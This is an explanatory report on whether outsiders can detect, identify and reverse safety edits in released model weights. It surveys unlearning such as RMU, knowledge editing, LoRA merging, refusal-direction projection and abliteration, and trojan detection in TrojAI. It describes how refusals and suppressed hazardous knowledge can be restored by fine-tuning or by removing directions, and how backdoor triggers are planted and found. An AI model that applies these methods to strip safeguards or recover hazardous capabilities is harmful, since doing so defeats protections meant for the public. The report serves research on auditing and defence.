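# Can outsiders detect and reverse-engineer safety edits in released model weights?

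## What is a safety edit, and what would it mean to find and undo one?

A safety edit is a change that a developer makes to an AI model's weights, after the model's main training, to remove or suppress unwanted behaviour or knowledge. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how the model turns input text into a prediction of what comes next. A developer who releases an open-weight model publishes those numbers, and anyone can then download, run and alter them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters outside the model then give little protection, because a user who runs the model at home can switch them off. Lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

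Suppose a developer trains a model that answers detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, then adjusts the weights until the model fails those questions. The developer publishes the adjusted checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and keeps the original, the checkpoint from just before the edit, private. Can someone who downloads the published checkpoint tell that it was edited, work out what the edit was for, and recover the pathogen knowledge?

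The case is close to what some laboratories want to do. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of giving authorised research and defence users a full model and the public a version with reduced hazardous capabilities. One method it tests, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards a random direction and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. RMU cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, from 83.2% to 44.1% on WMDP-Bio, a question set used as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge.

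Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data is a different kind of measure, because there is no earlier, more knowledgeable checkpoint to restore. An outsider has to teach the model the material from scratch, which tends to take more work. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that later training can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, while filtering the data beforehand is harder to undo. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) draws the same contrast, though its own tests on protein models showed that filtering does not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) either.

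Most papers use "unlearning" for any change that makes a trained model act as if it had never learned certain material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for something much stricter, exact unlearning. If F is the precisely specified part of a training set D that the model should forget, exact unlearning means that the edited weights have the same probability distribution as weights trained from scratch on D without F. If an edit met that standard, no test on the edited checkpoint alone could distinguish it from a model that had never seen F, and the weights would hold no trace of F to recover. Safety edits rarely aim for this standard. "Hazardous biology" does not pick out a definite list of training documents, and Yoon and colleagues classify what WMDP measures as the suppression of a capability. Suppression does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone, so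 it may be possible to detect and reverse the edit.

### What the outsider has to work with

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the main route through the stack the "residual stream". Each layer multiplies the stream's vector by a weight matrix to get its input, does its own computation, multiplies the result by another weight matrix, and adds it to the stream. At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's first vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

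An outsider with the released file can study the model's weight matrices and its activations. The weight matrices are fixed and can be inspected without running the model. The activations are the values that appear in the stream and inside the layers when the model processes a particular input, so they depend on which inputs the outsider tries. An edit to one matrix changes what one layer adds to the stream for some inputs, and every later layer works from the changed sum. The edit can therefore show up in both the weights and the activations, but it shows up in the activations only if the outsider tries an input that it affects.

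Much of the research on finding edits rests on a piece of linear algebra that a two-by-two example can show.

| | Original W | Edit ΔW | Released W′ = W + ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 4, 0 | 1, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Second row | 0, −2 | 2, 4 | 2, 2 |

The weight difference, ΔW, is the edited matrix minus the original. Its second row is twice its first, so both rows lie along the same direction, (1, 2). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, so ΔW has rank one. The original and edited matrices both have rank two, the maximum for a two-by-two matrix.

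Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by strength. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, write the decomposition as M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each v is an input direction, each u is the corresponding output direction, and each singular value σ is the strength of the piece. The edit in the table is one piece of strength 5 along (1, 2). The released matrix has two pieces, one of strength 6 along (2, 1) and one of strength 1 along (1, −2). Neither is the edit, because adding the edit to the original matrix blended the two.

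A person who sees only W′ faces a worse difficulty, which is that many histories fit it. Subtract a matrix with 1 in every position and what remains has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), which looks just as respectable an original as the true one. Nothing in the arithmetic favours either. Anyone who hopes to do better from a single checkpoint needs some further regularity, such as a typical shape for untouched matrices or a typical strength for edits. (The toy edit is also far too large. It is stronger than anything in the original matrix, whereas developers try to keep real edits from disturbing the rest of the model.)

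Low-rank changes are common in practice because they require training far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only an addition BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. If B has r columns and A has r rows, their product has rank at most r. For the largest GPT-3 model, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288, they found that an r of one or two could be enough. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while a rank-two addition takes 49,152 numbers. After training, the developer can merge the two by storing W₀ + BA, which has the same shape as W₀. Anyone who knows BA can subtract it to recover W₀, but an outsider who receives only the merged matrix does not have BA to subtract. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights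 of Generative Models*, observe that people who publish merged models implicitly assume that nobody can separate W₀ from BA.

### Detecting, identifying and reversing

Detection gives a yes-or-no answer, either about a particular fact or about the whole model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) presents classifiers that use a model's internal states and output probabilities to judge whether a particular fact has been edited. It leaves detecting whether a model has been edited at all to future work. The stranger with the biology model needs this broader test because they have no list of suspect facts to check. Documentation will seldom help. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten heavily downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025 and found no mention of tamper-resistant training, though they add that its absence from a report does not mean the developer did nothing.

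Identification means working out what the edit was for. Research on knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a trained model, defines this task precisely. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit swaps the object. In an example from Youssef and colleagues, an edit changes the model's completion of "The chancellor of Germany is" from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. They call the task "tracing" and concentrate on recovering the new object, because they are concerned with attackers who plant falsehoods, and the new object is what the attacker wanted the model to output. With a safety edit, the outsider is more interested in what the model would have output before, since the new output may be a refusal or incoherent text. A safety edit may also target a whole field of biology, which has no single subject or object. Success at tracing edited facts is therefore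 encouraging but inconclusive evidence that safety edits can be identified.

A safety edit can be reversed exactly or functionally. Exact reversal recovers the original weights. Horwitz and colleagues count it as successful when the distances between the true and recovered matrices, summed over all the fine-tuned layers, total less than a chosen precision ε. Functional reversal restores the suppressed behaviour, whichever weights produce it. Jin and colleagues gave the RMU-edited Qwen model 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, which raised its WMDP-Bio score from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the 83.2% it had before the edit, without recovering the original weights.

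An outsider could restore the original model's behaviour without recovering its weights, because many sets of weights, some far from the original, produce the same behaviour. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Recovering the exact original weights is much more than a misuser needs, but it restores every behaviour the edit suppressed, including those the outsider never thought to test.

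Functional reversal is hard to measure. If the fine-tuning data contains the missing biology, a higher score may reflect new learning rather than recovered knowledge, and only a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge can distinguish them. Breaking an edit also does not guarantee that the old behaviour returns. Youssef and colleagues measured separately how often the edited answer disappears and how often the original answer comes back, and their method removed the edited answer more often than it restored the original.

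### Four levels of access

The difficulty of each task depends heavily on what else the outsider can download, such as the base model (the pretrained model the developer started from) or siblings of the release (other models made from the same base).

| The outsider holds | What subtraction gives |
|---|---|
| The edited checkpoint alone | Nothing, as there is no second matrix to subtract |
| Siblings as well | The difference between two sets of changes, both unknown |
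| A public base model as well | All the changes since pretraining, with the safety edit among them |
| The original as well | The safety edit itself, ΔW |

Methods that use only the edited checkpoint are called "reference-free". In the biology case, outsiders have only that checkpoint if the developer has published nothing related. The toy example shows why this is the hardest situation.

Siblings help because subtracting one from the other cancels the unknown base. Horwitz and colleagues point out that if two models each add a low-rank change to the same matrix, the rank of their difference is at most the sum of the two ranks. Two rank-two changes to a matrix of size 12,288 would leave a difference of rank four at most, while the difference between two unrelated matrices of that size would almost certainly have rank 12,288. An outsider can therefore learn that the models share a base, and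 roughly how small the changes were, without having the base itself.

A public base model is easy to mistake for the model as it was just before the safety edit. Developers usually put a base model through several rounds of training to make it a usable assistant, and a safety edit may come last. Subtracting the base weights from the released weights then gives the combined changes from all the training, and a small edit can be hard to pick out among much larger changes unrelated to safety.

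An outsider who has the original model has nothing left to reverse, but identifying the edit can still matter. This situation arises when a developer publishes a model, later learns of a problem and issues a corrected version, because copies of the first version stay in circulation. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, consider a model edited to hide personal data. The older checkpoint still contains the data, but searching billions of parameters for it is impractical, and the difference between the two checkpoints shows an attacker where to look. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, object that access to both checkpoints is often unrealistic, particularly when the edit answers a legal request for deletion and the older model is no longer available.

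### Who the outsiders are

A misuser wants the pathogen knowledge and will use whatever method of functional reversal is easiest. An auditor or regulator may run the same procedure hoping that it fails. Baser and colleagues use the same assumptions for a malicious actor trying to recover personal information that a developer claims to have deleted and for a regulator checking whether the deletion worked. Successful recovery gives the malicious actor the data and shows the regulator that the developer did not delete it as claimed.

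Casper and colleagues report that platforms hosting open-weight models struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Hugging Face, the main public repository, held more than 395,000 open-weight text-generation checkpoints in August 2026, by Baser and colleagues' count. A detection test that needs little compute would help platforms notice, for instance, that an uploaded copy no longer carries the edit its developer made. Researchers want similar tools to trace what has happened to a model since its release, or to defend against malicious edits. Youssef and colleagues developed their reversal method to remove planted misinformation and bias, but the same mathematics applies to a suppression that a developer intended.

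Developers can also use these methods on their own models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before releasing them, to see what they could do without their refusals. A developer who finds at that stage that an edit can be undone can still strengthen it or withhold the model. Once the weights are public, an outsider may find the same weakness, and the developer cannot reliably recall the copies.

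## What shape do safety edits take in the weights?

An outsider looking for an edit has to guess its shape, which depends on how the developer made it. Some methods compute the weight difference, ΔW, from a formula that restricts it to a few directions. Others let training change any weight when doing so reduces the error, and only measuring the change can show how concentrated it is.

### Writing new facts into a matrix

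Each transformer layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block with two main weight matrices that processes one token's vector at a time. Researchers who edit facts treat the second matrix, W, as a memory that maps key vectors to value vectors. A key k represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value Wk carries what the model has learned about that subject. The MLP adds Wk to the residual stream.

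Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, rewrites one such pair. The editor runs the model on short texts ending in the subject and averages the resulting keys to get k. A search then finds a value v that makes the model give the new answer, for instance Paris as the Space Needle's location. The edited matrix must turn k into v while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible, and this least-squares problem has an exact solution:

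W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C = K₀K₀ᵀ, where the columns of K₀ are the keys of other text. The editor estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so ΔW has rank one no matter which fact is edited.

The toy edit in the first section fits this formula, with the identity matrix as C and (1, 2) as the key. The original matrix turns that key into (4, −4), and the edited matrix turns it into (9, 6). Both matrices turn the key (2, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 2), into (8, 2). Real keys overlap, so part of the change reaches other subjects. The C⁻¹ term reduces the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

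On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ROME made a false answer more likely than the true one in essentially all test cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompts were rephrased. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing.

A safety edit would usually have to change many facts. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stacks the keys of N facts as the columns of K and the required changes in their values as the columns of R:

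ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains how ROME and MEMIT differ. ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which gives a closed formula for a whole batch of edits. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. When each method was used to insert 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% and ROME on 50.2%.

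Sun and colleagues show that the rank of a MEMIT update generally equals the number of facts in the batch. The matrices that MEMIT edits in GPT-J have a maximum rank of 4,096, so a batch of 20 facts leaves a very low-rank difference (rank 20), while a batch of 10,000 can leave a full-rank one.

Edits made one after another do cumulative harm. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a continuous decline on neighbouring facts as ROME or MEMIT edits pile up in one model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, find the directions that those keys barely use, and build a projection matrix P that keeps only those directions. For a single batch the update is:

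ΔW = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

This ΔW maps every preserved key to nearly zero, so the old values barely change. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, against 65.7% with MEMIT. The score for preserving answers about neighbouring subjects was 67.9% with AlphaEdit, against 51.6% with MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit therefore greatly reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

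### Can these edits remove knowledge?

Replacing one fact with another is easier than making a model forget. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) tested editing on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, making an edit for every question in a tenth of the benchmark. Because the authors are invented, a Llama-2-7B model trained on only the other nine tenths shows what complete forgetting looks like.

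The forgetting score is the p-value from a statistical test comparing how strongly the edited model and the never-taught model favour right answers over wrong ones. A score above 0.05 counts as success. ROME reached 0.121 when the replacement answer was the word "dummy". That edit also damaged the rest of the model, which scored 0.153 on material it should have kept, compared with 0.614 for the never-taught model. When the replacement was a plausible false answer or a polite evasion, the ROME-edited model produced no output for many questions.

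None of the four conventional unlearning methods in the comparison passed the forgetting test, although one kept a utility score of 0.589. IKE balanced forgetting and utility best, with scores of 0.249 and 0.473, but it works by adding examples to the prompt and does not change the weights.

ROME's collapse is unsurprising, since Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues had already seen it degrade from 32 edits onwards. Hossain and Kagal did not test MEMIT or AlphaEdit, which can handle far more edits. But they cite Patil and colleagues, who found that facts deleted with ROME or MEMIT remained accessible in the model's hidden states and through rephrased questions. A developer might reasonably use such an edit to withhold a few named facts, such as a person's address. It is poorly suited to withholding a whole field, such as pathogen biology, because every key has to represent a subject.

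### Merging a low-rank fine-tune

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank of a weight change to at most a chosen r but doesn't fix its directions. For a safety edit, the developer trains the matrices B and A on refusals of harmful requests, or on pairs of responses with one preferred, and releases W′ = W + BA.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, used a LoRA trained on such pairs as a baseline for making several models of six to seven billion parameters less toxic. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one. Each layer's LoRA had rank 64, which limits the edit to about 1.6% of the available directions in a matrix with a full rank of 4,096.

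A merged LoRA usually changes many layers, whereas ROME changes one. No formula links the LoRA's directions to a subject, so outsiders can learn little about its purpose from its rank. The bound on the rank is still useful to them, and methods that recover weights from sibling models depend on it.

### Projecting a direction out

A developer can also stop a matrix from writing in a particular direction. If r is a vector of length one in the residual stream, the edit is:

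W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

The weight difference is −rrᵀW, which has rank one, and rᵀW′ is zero. Projecting r = (1, 0) out of the original toy matrix zeroes its first row, leaving the rows (0, 0) and (0, −2). Someone trying to recover the original matrix could not restore that row from r alone.

Uppaal and colleagues built their method, ProFS, on this operation. They run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtract the non-toxic activations from the toxic ones. They then remove the component of these differences that lies along the average non-toxic activation, which mostly encodes very common words. SVD gives the strongest remaining directions. In GPT-2, the top two corresponded to swear words and insults, while the third and fourth looked like general topics such as politics. Finally, they project the chosen directions out of the second MLP matrix in the middle and later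 layers, using two directions for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models.

With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8%. DPO reached about 36% with 2,000 pairs. ProFS raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 29.7 to 32.5. Skipping the step that protects common words lowered toxicity to 9.9% but raised perplexity to 94.9, and the model wrote nonsense. Even an edit of very low rank can therefore ruin a model if one direction is badly chosen.

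Uppaal and colleagues also found that the first training step of DPO moves the weights substantially along the same toxic directions, with more noise, so training and projection seem to produce related changes. Toxicity is a favourable case, though, because it shows up in word choice. Hazardous knowledge may not line up as neatly with a few output directions.

People who remove refusals from public models use the same algebra, with r as a direction associated with refusing. Hurtado (2026) notes in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* that a low-rank weight difference alone does not show whether an edit removed refusals or added them.

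### Training without a limit on rank

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method behind the biology example in the first section, has no formula for ΔW. Li and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 with the WMDP question set, train the model to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is hazardous text and y is ordinary text. At one chosen layer, h is the activations of the model being trained and h₀ is those of the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c is a scaling number, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part pulls the activations on hazardous text towards c·u, which leaves later layers little usable information, while the second protects the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Li and colleagues update only three neighbouring layers, so RMU is a localized edit, but the method doesn't restrict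 the edit's rank.

Circuit breakers, from Zou and colleagues in 2024, have a similar two-part loss with a different first part. In place of a random target, it penalises any remaining similarity between the new and old activations on harmful content:

L = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖

Circuit-breaker training lowers the cosine between the model's new and original activations on harmful content. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the activations away from their original direction. The aim is to disrupt a harmful answer while the model is writing it, whatever the prompt. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers through LoRA, so the edit is low-rank. Full fine-tuning with the same loss would not guarantee a low-rank edit.

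Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A developer may train the model on refusals, use DPO, or raise the loss on unwanted responses while lowering it on acceptable ones.

### Evidence from 2024 that safety is concentrated

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They built an artificial language in which every input combines an operation with a text to apply it to. Whether an input is safe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless when applied to a cycle but not to a bomb. They trained small transformers to follow the instructions, then fine-tuned them to give an empty answer to unsafe combinations. To get ΔW, they subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it.

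In the last two layers, ΔW mostly wrote into directions that the matrix could not produce before fine-tuning. A few of its input directions responded strongly to unsafe inputs, while ΔW had almost no effect on safe ones. Moving the weights further along ΔW after training made the weakest fine-tuned model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) without hurting its performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced activations so similar to those of safe inputs that ΔW barely affected them.

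The team repeated parts of this on Llama 2 and Llama 3, with similar results. They compared the pretrained models with their chat versions, so the difference included everything the developer, Meta, did to turn the models into assistants. Only the artificial-language work cleanly separated safety training from other training.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched finished Llama-2-chat models for the weights that refusals depend on. They estimated how much each individual entry in the weight matrices, which they call a "neuron", mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. They then set to zero the entries that were important only for refusing.

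In Llama-2-7B-chat, removing under 3% of the weight entries made nearly all harmful requests succeed. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks, initially 0.58, stayed above 0.5. A second search, for directions instead of entries, needed fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix. Separating safety from general ability was essential, because removing the single direction most important to refusals, without checking what else depended on it, cut accuracy to 0.38.

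Wei and colleagues found a small set of weights that refusals cannot do without, but the training that created the refusals may have changed many others. They had no earlier checkpoint to subtract, so these numbers do not describe a safety edit, although people often use them to say that safety is a thin layer. Their own follow-up also suggests caution about that reading. When they froze the most safety-relevant 48% of the weights and fine-tuned the rest on 50 harmless examples, harmful requests succeeded 91% of the time, the same as with nothing frozen. They suggest that the fine-tuning opened new routes around the frozen weights.

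*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) later questioned whether safety has its own region at all. It also cites research on a "safety basin" around a model's weights. Random changes within the basin leave refusals intact, while fine-tuning moves the model out of it. If so, the direction of a change matters as well as its location.

### Refusal in several directions

The simplest account of refusal also dates from 2024. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a single direction. Removing this direction from the residual stream stopped models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

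In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone is the set of combinations λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … where the b's are directions at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. Directions throughout the cone control refusal, though less reliably as its dimension grows, especially in smaller models.

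Directions at right angles can still interact, because removing one in an early layer may weaken the other in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that can each be removed without changing the others' strength at any layer. They found several, and removing more of them at once weakened Gemma 2 2B's refusals further. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, although they optimised every direction on the same target responses.

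Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but different. Yet adding any one of them had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction suppressed refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

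A single direction is therefore a convenient way to control refusal, but it doesn't fully describe it. An outsider who finds a direction that switches refusals on and off cannot assume that safety training added that one, since other directions have the same effect. The edit could still be low-rank, because five or even 11 directions are very few compared with several thousand.

### Which edits are low-rank?

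| Edit | Weight difference | Limit on its rank |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, scaled | One |
| MEMIT or AlphaEdit, single batch | RKᵀ times a correction matrix | The number of facts |
| Merged LoRA, including circuit breakers trained that way | BA | The chosen r |
| Projection | −rrᵀW for each direction removed | The number of directions |
| RMU | No formula | None, but only a few layers change |
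| Full fine-tuning | No formula | None |

The first four are low-rank by construction, provided the batch of facts or the chosen r is small. These rank limits apply to each matrix separately, and successive edits can increase the total rank. Rounding the released weights adds tiny errors in every direction, so a rank-one edit appears as one large singular value followed by many very small ones.

Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of ΔW, so only measurement can show whether the change is approximately low-rank. Almost every singular value will be above zero, so the test is how far the largest ones dominate. Hurtado measures this with the rank-one energy, σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which equals 1 for an exact rank-one edit. It stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen models. Those runs made the models stop refusing, so they are only indirect evidence about training that adds refusals. Jain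 and colleagues' experiments test that case directly, mostly at small scale. High rank-one energy is also not inevitable, since it fell to 0.29 when Hurtado trained a Qwen model specifically to avoid detection.

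## How well do trojan detectors work, and do they carry over to safety edits?

Most research on detecting hidden changes to weights is about trojans, also called backdoors. An attacker usually plants a trojan by altering a small share of the training examples, adding a trigger such as an odd phrase to each and replacing the correct answer. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but agrees with the user's suggestion if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Ordinary testing will miss the trojan unless a tester happens to type that phrase.

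Like a trojan, a safety edit makes a model behave differently on some inputs and normally on the rest, so methods that find trojans might find safety edits too. Plenty of evidence shows how well these methods find trojans. In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched TrojAI, a programme run as a series of competitions. In a typical round, teams received models labelled as clean or trojaned, built a detector, and sent it to a server that tested it on models the teams had not seen.

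The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, describes two main families of detector. Weight analysis examines the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. The usual score for both is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

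### Weight analysis

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average weight sizes of clean and trojaned image classifiers from TrojAI overlapped too much to tell the two apart, even though trojaned models might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each weight matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain evidence of the trojans.

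Their own detector learns from examples which weights to look at. It needs a set of models with the same architecture, some clean and some trojaned, and works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of the public model from which all the others came, and divide each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries to put the models on a common scale.
2. Train a small classifier on each matrix alone, and keep the 25 matrices that best separate clean from trojaned models.
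3. Within those matrices, test every single weight as a detector in its own right. Keep the 1,000 weights with the largest |AUC − 0.5|, since a weight that is reliably low in trojaned models is as informative as one that is reliably high.
4. Fit a logistic regression, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b)), where x is the list of 1,000 weights, p is the estimated probability of a trojan, and training sets a and b.

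The final step separates clean models from trojaned ones with a linear classifier, which is about the simplest kind available. Even so, the detector matched or beat the best competing entry in three of six TrojAI rounds.

| TrojAI round | AUC of the linear classifier | AUC of the best other entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
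| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The classifier did little better than guessing in round 13, where the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. A new trigger alone doesn't necessarily make it fail. When Huster and colleagues trained a version of it on small image classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on classifiers with another kind, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0.

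Subtracting the shared base model requires access to it, but the classifier did fairly well without that step. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. Having too few labelled models hurt performance more. The method generally needs about 50, but round 9 supplied only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. Adding more models brought the average AUC for that round to 0.77.

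When models are trained from random weights, neurons that do the same job end up in different positions in each model, which makes detection harder. Sorting the entries of each weight matrix by value before classification raised the AUC on one set of digit recognisers from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting usually makes detection slightly worse for models fine-tuned from the same base, because their neurons already line up.

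The main advantage of weight analysis is speed. Another TrojAI team gave a classifier simple statistics for each weight matrix, such as its mean, norm and largest singular values. In four of seven rounds, checking every model took about 12 minutes or less. Accuracy was less reliable, with an AUC of 0.99 in two of the three malware-detection rounds and 0.72 in the third.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and significantly worse on large ones. A small model needs large, conspicuous changes to learn a trojan, while a large one can combine many slight changes into a strong effect. They add that the larger number of features in a large model may also contribute, because the classifier then needs more training examples. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned fine-tunes of language models from their weights, in which the AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion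 parameters to 0.65 at seven billion, and many open-weight models are now far larger.

A negative result from Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, supports the same conclusion. Earlier research found that when an image classifier is trojaned to assign any image with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, its last-layer weights for that class tend to be larger than those for the other classes. Hussain and colleagues looked for this signature in trojaned versions of nine code models, which judged whether a program was vulnerable or whether two programs were duplicates. They did not find it, even though the trojans usually worked.

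Hussain and colleagues then froze every layer except the last and trained the trojan into that layer alone. Some of these trojans worked more than 60% of the time, but the signature still did not appear. They suggest it was missing because larger models spread a trojan over more weights, and because subtle triggers, such as a line of code that does nothing, need only small changes. The frozen models count against the first explanation, because the trojan could not spread beyond the last layer. The study checked for one signature by eye, so a trained classifier might have done better.

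### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger by optimization. The searcher picks an output that a trojan might produce, inserts a random candidate trigger into ordinary inputs, and measures how far the model is from giving that output. The searcher then uses the gradient of this measure to adjust the candidate and bring the model closer to the output, and repeats the measurement and adjustment many times. If a very small pattern ends up producing the output on nearly every input, the model probably has a trojan.

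Text is awkward to search in this way, because the gradient suggests tiny adjustments and there is no token slightly different from "cat". One TrojAI method, DBS, searches over weighted averages of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The share of token i in the average is

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the search adjusts the z's and T is a "temperature". At a high temperature many tokens have a substantial share, so small adjustments are possible. As the temperature falls, the average settles on a single real token. DBS lowers it gradually, because a search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't work.

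For large language models, the searcher usually doesn't know the attacker's chosen output either. BAIT, the method that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, looks for that output instead of the trigger. A model trained to recite a fixed sentence tends to continue that sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts and follows the most probable continuations. It flags the model if one token starts a sentence that the model completes with near certainty whatever the prompt. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned, while five adapted trigger searches averaged 0.61.

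Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Inversion methods from a team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds on images and text, then 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. Inversion needs much more computing than weight analysis. However, it produces a suspected trigger or output to test, while a weight classifier gives only a probability.

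The perfect score came under favourable conditions. The models had seven billion parameters, the triggers and responses were fixed strings of words, and the organisers admitted only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on a small set of models with less reliable trojans. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Weak trojans had affected detectors much less in an earlier question-answering round, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which a search over short strings will not find.

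### A working trigger and the planted trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, a separate competition, shows that trigger inversion can succeed without revealing what the attacker did. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers planted 1,000 trojans in a Pythia language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target sentences. Contestants received all the target sentences and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

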